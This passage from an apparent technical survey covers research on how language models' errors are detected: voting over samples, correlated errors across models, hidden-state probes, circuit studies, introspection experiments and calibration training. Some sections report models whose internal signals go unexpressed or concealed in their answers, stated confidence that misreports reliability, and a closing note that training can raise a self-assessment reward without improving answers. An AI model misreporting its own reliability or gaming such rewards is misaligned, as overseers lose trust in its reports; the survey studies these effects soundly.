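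| Test set | 8 billion weights, off | 8 billion, on | 32 billion, off | 32 billion, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA (science, four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning than without it in all ten comparisons. This consistent pattern is stronger evidence than any single comparison, since four of the ten 95% intervals include zero. All ten comparisons come from only two models.

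The reasoning mode also made fewer errors, so its averages covered fewer and perhaps harder problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where each mode gave at least two wrong answers. The index was again higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

This did not make voting less useful overall. The spread of errors affects a vote only when fewer than half of the samples are right, because a right answer with a majority always wins. Reasoning cut the average share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6%, a factor of 2.7. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors that single answers made, both for models that reasoned and for models that did not.

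Agreement also remained a good detector on average. With the smaller Qwen3 model, agreement had an AUROC on MATH-500 of 0.95 without reasoning and 0.92 with it. On the other four test sets together, the figures were 0.87 and 0.81. Althoubi tried to improve on a plain vote by giving more weight to answers with better confidence signals, such as higher token probabilities. None of 280 combinations of method, model and test set gave a significant gain, mainly because the weights changed the winning answer in only 1.5% of cases.

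### Agreement on a letter

On hard multiple-choice questions, high agreement can be weak evidence that an answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 students on a graduate course put questions to three OpenAI models, repeating each question 50 times, for 265,000 samples in all. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, only slightly below the 52% error rate for its majority answers overall.

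The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave a better signal when it wrote out its reasoning. Its majority answers were wrong 42% of the time overall but 28% of the time when agreement was high. The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, but Ding reran part of the comparison with a fixed version and again found that GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than the smaller model's but were no more accurate. Some questions also seem to have wrong answer keys, which would make a correct model look confidently wrong.

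Samples can agree on a letter for reasons unrelated to the option's content. As a control, Ding put 48 of the questions to two of the models with the answer options in their original order and in two shuffled orders. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content across the orders for only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, although with so few questions the 95% intervals overlap.

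Reshuffling the multiple-choice options before every sample makes the repetition more informative. A model that prefers a particular letter will then give answers that differ in content, and a vote can expose the disagreement. If the user asks the question in exactly the same way each time, all the answers share the bias.

Lucky guesses also limit error detection on multiple-choice tests. Gemma-3-12B, one of the models in Althoubi's study, got 38.6% of GPQA questions right, where guessing gives 25%. If it either knew an answer or guessed at random, it knew 18.1% of the answers, and more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses. Nothing inside the model would distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so no detector of this kind could exceed an AUROC of about 0.74. Agreement between repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.61.

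### Programs written separately

One way to avoid repeating the same mistake is to get each copy from a different source. Software engineers tried this long before language models existed, with N-version programming. Several teams write the same program without consulting one another, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

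Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. Six never failed, and all were right on more than 99% of the tests.

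But their failures were far from independent. If they had been independent, the individual failure rates imply that two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests, but they did so on 1,255. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees.

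Advocates of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson rejected their account of it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, they had studied a single application and concluded only that voting may give less reliability than the theory predicts.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Working from the same specification, 23 models wrote programs in three languages, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

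Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 tests, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 131. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times, because the other two programs in its group outvoted it. Among the groups that failed at all, the average was about 416, so nearly all of them must have failed on about the same number of tests. Many programs shared one geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. When two programs in a group had this mistake, they outvoted the third.

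### Shared errors across language models

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. This doesn't prove that the models share a defect, since some wrong options are more plausible than others, but a vote can settle on a shared wrong answer whatever the cause.

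More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so a panel of more accurate models will not necessarily give more reliable verdicts.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much independent information such a jury contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. If k judges' errors have an average correlation φ, they are worth about

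k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, that is 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

When all nine judges on the panel agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The whole panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the errors the judges shared may be defensible readings.

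Other recent measurements point the same way:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

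Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all of them fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on MATH-500. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Voting among these models could not have exceeded 94.8% accuracy on those 330 problems, since a vote can only return an answer that some model gave. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 cases, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong.

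Tan and colleagues report a much smaller overlap. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with the 60% that Kim, Garg and colleagues found, because they counted only questions on which both models were wrong. For example, if the second model is wrong on 30% of the first one's errors and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the overlap is 18%. Requiring every sample to repeat the error would reduce it further. Llama-3.1-70B is also five times larger than Qwen2.5-14B, so it could probably answer many of the questions that the smaller model could not.

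### Reading a second model's hidden states

The small overlap led Tan and colleagues to try a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe on the verifier's hidden states scores the answer. The final score is a weighted average of this score and the score from a probe on the first model. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a Qwen2.5-14B verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

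The gain could come from errors that differ between models or simply from a better-informed reader. Tan and colleagues' comparison of four verifiers for Qwen2.5-7B helps to separate the two. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself scored 0.825, and the alternatives scored:

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
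| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

The small verifiers had no more knowledge than the first model, but combining the probes still added 0.01 to 0.02, and more when the verifier came from another family. The probes' errors must therefore have differed somewhat. Most of the improvement from the large verifiers did not depend on the first model's hidden states. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight for the first model's probe was zero.

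Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the two effects separately. They gave pairs of models the same true and false claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. If the models wrongly accept fractions p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a fraction

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

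With p₁ = p₂ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, the probability that both models are wrong is 0.04 + 0.048, or 8.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 lowers it to 7.2%, while halving one model's error rate instead lowers it to 5.6%.

Across 15 models and five datasets, both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of the models' own outputs. The researchers had adjusted the outputs to accept as many claims as the probes did. The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent than the outputs' errors, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25.

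Pairing models from different families helped little. With one kind of probe, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share was slightly higher across families. Output codes had benefited from classifiers that learned separately, but these language models still shared much of their error despite being trained separately.

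Gorbett and colleagues also trained detectors to find the false claims among those that both models' probes had accepted. A detector that used both models' hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets, and one that used only the more informative model's hidden states did slightly better. This supports the view that a cross-model probe succeeds mainly when the second model's hidden states are more informative, and that combining both models' states adds little.

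Some shared errors can be detected without labels. The researchers paired each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, which is the odd-parity rule that Contrast-Consistent Search uses. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the outputs, depending on the dataset. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its two answers formed a valid codeword even though both were wrong.

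## Circuit and intervention studies: whether the network uses a check of its own

A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model itself never uses. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a simple memory task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. The prompt sets one key to "apple", adds filler text, sets another key to "banana", adds more filler, and asks for the value of the first key. In one test with filler passages of 256 tokens, a probe on the last layer of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights recovered the right value in 74% of the trials the model got wrong, compared with about 2% for guessing.

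To find out which information a model uses, researchers change its internal activity and see whether the output changes. The standard method, activation patching, takes three runs:

1. Run the model on one prompt and save its internal activity.
2. Run it on another prompt that differs in one respect and leads to a different answer.
3. Run the other prompt again, but replace the activity of one component with the activity saved in step 1.

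If the answer moves towards the one from step 1, the component carries information that affects the answer. Suppose the logit margin of "invalid" over "valid" is 3 in step 1, −1 in step 2 and 2 in step 3. The patch moves the margin by three of the four units between the two prompts, so it recovers 75% of the difference.

A successful patch shows that a component's activity is enough to change the answer. It doesn't show that the model needs this component, because other components may have the same effect. To test whether it does, researchers remove the activity and see whether the model performs worse.

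### Consistency heads

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four small language models judge a worked sum. A typical solution reads "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the model has to complete a statement saying whether the solution is valid or invalid. The researchers put a wrong number in the sum, in the conclusion, or in both. They paired each faulty solution with a sound one and counted a pair as correct only if the model judged both solutions correctly, so random verdicts would score 25%.

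| Model | Wrong number in the sum | Wrong number in the conclusion | Same wrong number in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

The models usually caught the error in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" but missed the error in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". The mathematics model was the best at catching a single wrong number and the worst at catching the same wrong number repeated.

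To see why, Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for which connections between components drive the verdict. Patching every connection separately would take too many runs, so they estimated each connection's effect by multiplying the difference in activity between the two prompts by the rate at which the verdict responds to that activity. In each model, between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce the model's preference for one verdict almost exactly.

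Many of these connections were in the middle layers, at the number in the conclusion. They included certain attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. When the two numbers matched, these heads strongly linked each digit of the conclusion to the corresponding digit of the sum. When the numbers were 16 and 13, the heads linked only the first digits. Bertolazzi and colleagues named them consistency heads.

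The researchers then tested whether these heads control the verdict. They ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on solutions with the same wrong number in both places, but gave six consistency heads the attention pattern from a solution with only one wrong number. The model then rejected many more of the faulty solutions. Changing consistency heads in the same way had a similar effect in the other three models. However, the researchers had multiplied the inserted patterns by more than 3, so the experiment shows that the heads can change the verdict but not how much they contribute at their normal strength.

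Consistency heads perform a duplication check on the two copies of the number in the written text. Any matching pair is a codeword, whether it is 13 and 13 or 16 and 16. The minimum distance is 2, so the check detects a change to one copy but misses the same change to both. True duplication, which takes the fewest resources of any check for operations such as AND, would add 5 and 8 again to get the second copy.

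All four models did that addition correctly for every sum in the test, but the result comes too late for the check to use. Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 28 layers, and its six consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13. These heads can use only what earlier layers have computed, and probes could recover the correct sum only from later layers.

Bertolazzi and colleagues confirmed this explanation by adding the layer-22 hidden state at the first digit of the written result to the layer-1 hidden state at the second digit. Every result in the test lay between 10 and 19, so the first digit was always 1 and only the second could be wrong. When a solution has "16" instead of "13", the late layers are already predicting the 3 at the first digit. The transfer probably makes this prediction available to the early layers as they process the 6. Accuracy rose by about 81 percentage points on solutions with a repeated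 wrong number, with no marked loss on solutions where only the sum was wrong. The mathematics model and Phi-3-Mini also improved significantly.

Results from Phi-3-Mini give the explanation some further support. It was the only model in which a probe could already predict the correct sum from the middle layers with significant accuracy, and it detected more of the repeated errors than any other model. However, the evidence is limited to small models and sums of two single digits. A model that writes out its own calculation before judging may not have this problem, because the result would then return to the first layer as text.

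### A signal just after the answer

A model can't check a recalled fact by repeating a calculation, so any check has to work in some other way. Kumaran and colleagues, whose probe predicted which of a Gemma model's revisions would succeed, looked for such a check in the hidden state at the line break after the answer. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, and the request to judge the answer comes after the line break, so any signal there forms without the request.

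The hypothesis comes from research on human decisions. If the same signal both selects an answer and determines the confidence in it, the selected answer always has the highest confidence, and the system cannot conclude that it made a mistake. Detecting an error requires a partly separate evaluation. For example, a person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

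Gemma answered 75.5% of 7,227 trivia questions correctly. When shown its answers again, it accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. At those rates, out of 1,000 answers it would reject about 78 of the 245 wrong ones and 15 of the 755 right ones, so most of its rejections would be justified.

The researchers tried to predict which wrong answers the model would reject. The probabilities of the answer's tokens did no better than chance (AUROC 0.481), while the model's stated confidence reached 0.737 and the hidden state at the line break reached 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the analysis. The hidden state therefore already contained much of the verdict before the request, and the stated confidence conveyed only part of it. These figures measure how well each signal predicts the model's verdict, not whether the answer is correct. Even a probe that predicted every verdict perfectly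 would miss the 68% of wrong answers that the model did not reject.

When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, whether or not the model had rejected the old one. The probe predicted these successes with an AUROC of 0.614 on Gemma and 0.774 on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. On the Qwen model, the best predictor based on the model's outputs reached 0.568. When the researchers showed Gemma wrong answers it had not written, the probe's AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86. These successes may be easier to predict, because Gemma often knew the right answer to those questions and only had to give it again.

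To test whether the model uses the signal, Kumaran and colleagues intervened on 1,000 questions. They measured the quality of the verdicts by d′ (d-prime), which is

z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted).

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. For 98% and 68%, these are 2.05 and 0.47, so d′ is about 1.6. A model that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0. The results were:

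| Intervention | d′ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.17 |
| Answer tokens replaced by averages | 0.09 |
| Same, with the line break's state restored at layer 30 | 0.89 |
| Same, with the last answer token's state restored at layer 15 | 1.23 |
| Answer intact, last answer token's state removed at layer 27 | 0.82 |
| Answer intact, both states removed at layer 27 | 0.31 |

Restoring the line break's state recovered 74% of the lost ability ((0.89 − 0.09)/(1.17 − 0.09) = 0.74). Removing that state alone, with the answer intact, had almost no effect at any layer. The signal at the line break is therefore sufficient for much of the model's error detection but not necessary. The last answer token seems to carry much of the same information, which would explain why removing both states impaired detection more than removing either one.

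Restoring the states of two later tokens had no effect, even though a probe could predict the verdict from those states. The fact that a probe works well at a token therefore doesn't mean that the model uses the information stored there.

The patch restored the whole hidden state at the line break, and that state may contain the answer as well as an evaluation of it. If so, later layers could have used the restored answer to make a new judgement.

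### A default "can't answer" response

A different mechanism acts before the model writes its answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to questions about people. They found a group of features, labelled "can't answer", that is active by default and leads the model to decline. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this group, so the model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features during the Batkin question, the model claimed that he plays chess.

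This circuit resembles the signal in the earlier birthday example, which showed only whether the model had learned a date for a person. But the circuit responds to the name, even if the model doesn't know the fact being asked about. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. The Anthropic researchers suggest that the familiar name had switched off the default refusal. The circuit also can't compare one answer with another, because it acts before there is an answer.

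### The knowing-saying gap

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) studied calculations that continue from a wrong intermediate result. They gave models arithmetic problems of two to four steps, with the first step already solved. In half of the cases they compared, the given result was wrong, for example too large by 1 or by a factor of 10. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion weights, one both with and without written reasoning.

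A probe distinguished wrong intermediate results from right ones with an AUROC of at least 0.985 in every model. Signals from the output probabilities reached at most 0.694. When the models answered without reasoning, none expressed any doubt in its written answers in 258 trials each. When the researchers required a confidence score, nearly all the scores were extreme, and answers with very low scores were wrong about as often as answers with very high ones.

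Goel and colleagues call this contrast the knowing-saying gap, but it's unclear how much the models know. Most of the probe's success appeared after a single layer, when its AUROC had risen from 0.5 to about 0.9. Bertolazzi and colleagues recovered even the sum of two single digits mainly from later layers, so the early signal probably doesn't come from redoing the calculation. The probe may partly detect unusual numbers. For example, if correct results in these problems tend to be round, adding 1 makes them look unusual.

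Two controls make a purely superficial explanation less likely. The probe worked equally well on problems outside its training data. When the researchers left one of five error types out of training, the probe's AUROC on that type was still above 0.91, even for results that were off by 1. But a number that looks odd in one way may also look odd in others, so these controls don't show that the model had computed the correct result.

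The signal did not predict which wrong intermediate results would spoil the final answer (the probe's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53). The estimate is rough because the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even with correct intermediate results, so there were few right answers to spoil. Still, a monitor based on this probe would flag nearly every wrong intermediate result without showing which ones would spoil the final answer.

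The researchers also had the model redo the previous step whenever the probe raised an alarm, then continue from the new result. The share of cases with an alarm fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve correspondingly. This suggests that whatever the probe detects was not the main cause of the wrong answers.

Another policy generated several versions of the next step and kept the one with the lowest probe score. In the largest model, it corrected four wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong. This result is promising, but four cases are far too few to establish a benefit. Goel and colleagues conclude only that a probe can read the signal. They did not run activation patching to test whether the models use it.

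### Resistance to steering

Some models interrupt themselves after an outside disturbance, which seems to require a check that affects the output. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models, adding a fixed direction to their hidden states as they wrote. Weak steering had little effect, as expected from activation plateaus, and very strong steering made the text incoherent, so they chose a strength that pulled the answer off topic but left it readable.

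In one trial, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while pushing it towards the topic of body positions. The model began writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, even though the researchers were still pushing it towards body positions. The new explanation was mostly sound but included an irrelevant reference to a law of optics.

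Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%. The counts include only explicit restarts, not cases where a model drifted back to the topic without comment. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials.

To find parts of the larger model that contribute to the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues compared its activity on matched and mismatched question-answer pairs. They found 26 features that responded differently to the two kinds of pair. Setting these features to zero reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features with similar activity did not reduce successful recoveries. The features therefore help to cause the restarts, but about three-quarters of the restarts occurred without them.

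The off-topic text, rather than the steering, seems to trigger the restarts. When the researchers gave the off-topic beginnings of steered answers to the same model without steering, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching steered runs. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering, so the steering itself made correction harder.

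It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic afterwards. The researchers let the steered model continue from three starting points and rated the relevance of what followed. The average score was 8.7 with no text to continue from, 30.4 after an ordinary passage on the right topic, and 54.5 in the model's own text after a restart. Recent words on the right topic account for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from some internal resistance, or simply because a phrase such as "Wait, I made a mistake!" has a greater effect on what the model writes next.

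Telling the model to stop and return to the topic after any digression raised the restart rate to 31.7%, so the model could make this comparison more often than it did by default. But comparing an answer with the topic of the question is easier than checking whether the answer is true. An answer that dates the Battle of Hastings to 1067 would pass this kind of check because it is on topic.

### Concept injection

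Other experiments test whether a model can report a disturbance to its hidden states before the disturbance has affected its text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested Anthropic models with a method called concept injection. For a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's hidden state after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the resulting pattern to the hidden states while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

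At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and identified the concept in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect one in 100 trials without an injection, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. To check whether injected patterns simply make the model say yes, a control used the same patterns with unrelated questions and found no increase in yes answers.

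The test measures whether the model notices an internal disturbance, not whether it notices a false answer. The model has not answered a factual question at that point, and the researcher knows exactly what has changed. The result also depended on telling the model about thought injection. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the injection.

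A model's hidden states may contain information that its answers leave out. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, which then denied any injection. They applied the model's output weights to hidden states at intermediate layers to see which words those states made most likely. The words showed clear signs that the model had detected the injection, but these faded in the final layers. The signal was therefore present but mostly concealed, in the terms that Villuri and colleagues used for missing verdicts. Adding accurate information to the prompt about how such introspection can work raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

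Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, questioned whether models that pass such tests detect injections specifically. The models they tested could not reliably tell a change to the hidden states from a change to the input text. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. Detecting anomalies would still help catch wrong answers that arise in unusual ways, such as through a hardware fault, but not falsehoods learned in training.

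*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reassessed a year of injection research by repeating earlier experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other explanations can account for much of the apparent introspection. For example, a model may deny an injection because of how it describes itself as an AI, whatever its hidden states contain. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are models whose hidden states only their developers can access, so Shiller argues that researchers at those companies now have to show that their models are different.

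Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to an error check. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 for the first word that came to mind after a sentence, but forced the response to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into the hidden states before the forced word, the model more often claimed the word was intentional. Injecting the pattern after the word had no similar effect.

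Lindsey thinks the model compares the text with its earlier plan for what to say. The injected pattern might instead work like an earlier mention of bread, which would make the word seem less out of place. If Lindsey is right, the comparison can detect a word that the model did not plan. But if a model plans to write 1067 and then writes it, the text matches the plan, so the comparison finds no error even if the answer is wrong.

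## Training experiments: teaching a model to report its own reliability

The checks in the last section emerged without deliberate training, and they missed many wrong answers. Researchers have also tried training models to check their own answers, usually by estimating the probability that each answer is right. Like a check bit sent with data, this estimate accompanies the answer, but no fixed rule computes it from the answer, so the model has to learn to produce it from questions with known answers.

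### Rewarding honest confidence

A grader can see whether an answer was right, but not how confident the model should have been. Proper scoring rules get round this problem. They are penalties whose expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. A common one is the Brier score, (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a model that is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

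p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero only if q = p, and the second doesn't depend on q. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the expected penalty is therefore 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.5 and 0.30 if it reports 1.0. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between q and a, the same model's expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.0, so training would teach it to overstate its reliability.

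A model can be perfectly calibrated without flagging any of its wrong answers. If it is right on 70% of questions and assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer, its AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score rewards a model for giving higher confidence to the questions it is more likely to get right. If the model has a 100% chance of being right on half the questions and a 40% chance on the rest, reporting those figures instead of 0.7 lowers the average penalty from 0.21 to 0.12. But if nothing inside the model distinguishes the two groups, it can't do better than reporting 0.7 for every question.

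### Predicting accuracy before answering

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) examined what models learn from this kind of training. They trained ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion weights, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, so their accuracy on each question could be measured exactly, as the probability they gave to the correct letter.

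A linear probe on the last hidden state produced the prediction. Training adjusted the probe and a small set of added weights to bring the prediction closer to the true accuracy. The original model gave the answers and the adjusted copy only made predictions, so training could not affect the answers.

The questions covered general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The test questions came from categories absent from training, such as ophthalmology in medicine and multiplication by a one-digit number in arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with their accuracy at 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, though some of the rise may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of a written percentage.

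Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with a second quantity, the concentration of the model's probabilities over the M options:

1 − H / log M.

Here H is the entropy of those probabilities. The result is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. For Qwen3.5-9B on four-option questions, the trained confidence had these correlations:

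| Test questions | Position of the probe | With true accuracy | With concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | End of the network | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Medicine | Middle | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic | End | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Arithmetic | Middle | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Confidence followed concentration more closely in medicine and accuracy more closely in arithmetic, at least with the probe at the end. The arithmetic test questions were much more similar to the training questions than the medical ones were. When Yax and colleagues gave the arithmetic-trained models academic or medical questions, the models' confidence followed concentration instead. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence was closer to accuracy for questions that resembled the training data and closer to concentration for those that did not.

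The models learned to follow concentration early in training. They later came to predict accuracy almost perfectly on the academic and medical questions they trained on, but this skill did not carry over to new subjects. Yax and colleagues compare it to that of an outside observer who has learned which topics a model is good at. In arithmetic, the experiment does not rule out another explanation, that the adjusted copy learned to solve the problems better than the original model and could therefore recognise the original's mistakes.

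Concentration doesn't depend on which option is correct. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. The concentration is 0.88 whether the favoured option is right or wrong, although the accuracy is 0.97 if it is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A flag that follows concentration gives both answers the same high score, so it catches low-confidence errors but misses high-confidence ones, including self-consistent errors. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although its true accuracy was close to zero on many of them.

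The penalty for wrong predictions does not prevent this. If 80% of such 97% answers are right in a new subject, the best single prediction for all of them is about 0.78. That prediction is accurate on average, but it does not distinguish the 20% that are wrong from the rest.

Other work is broadly consistent with these findings. Kumaran (2026) gave models the option to abstain and reached the conclusion in the paper's title, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) found that training improved models' confidence estimates in unseen domains, including medicine and law. But training on confidence in single answers did not help models choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right. The improvement in new domains doesn't contradict Yax and colleagues, because a flag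 that tracks concentration is also much better than an uninformative one.

### Calibration rewards

Many models now learn to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on whether the answer is correct, a lucky guess gets the same score as a justified answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the model state its confidence after each answer and subtracted the Brier score of that confidence from the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer.

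The model was a version of Qwen with 7 billion weights, trained on 20,000 questions that each came with eight paragraphs of text. Some questions were much harder than others because none, one or both of the two relevant paragraphs had been removed. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, with answers grouped by confidence. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

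| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a second model trained to judge its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Calibration improved far more than error detection. By the earlier estimate, a flag with an AUROC of 0.69 catches only about 28% of wrong answers if it also flags 10% of right ones. On questions the model wasn't trained on, its confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, and it sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers.

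In mathematics, the calibration reward lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. Damani and colleagues suggest that using one model both to answer and to flag errors may help, because the flag can draw on the computation that produced the answer. In the table, the single model does have the higher AUROC, particularly on unfamiliar questions, but on the mathematics problems the second model scored higher, at 0.78 compared with 0.67.

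### When the flag improves and the answers do not

Using one model both to answer and to flag its wrong answers also carries a risk that training will raise the model's reward without making its answers more reliable. The flag shares its weights with the answer, so unlike a parity check, it can change as training adjusts those weights to raise the reward.

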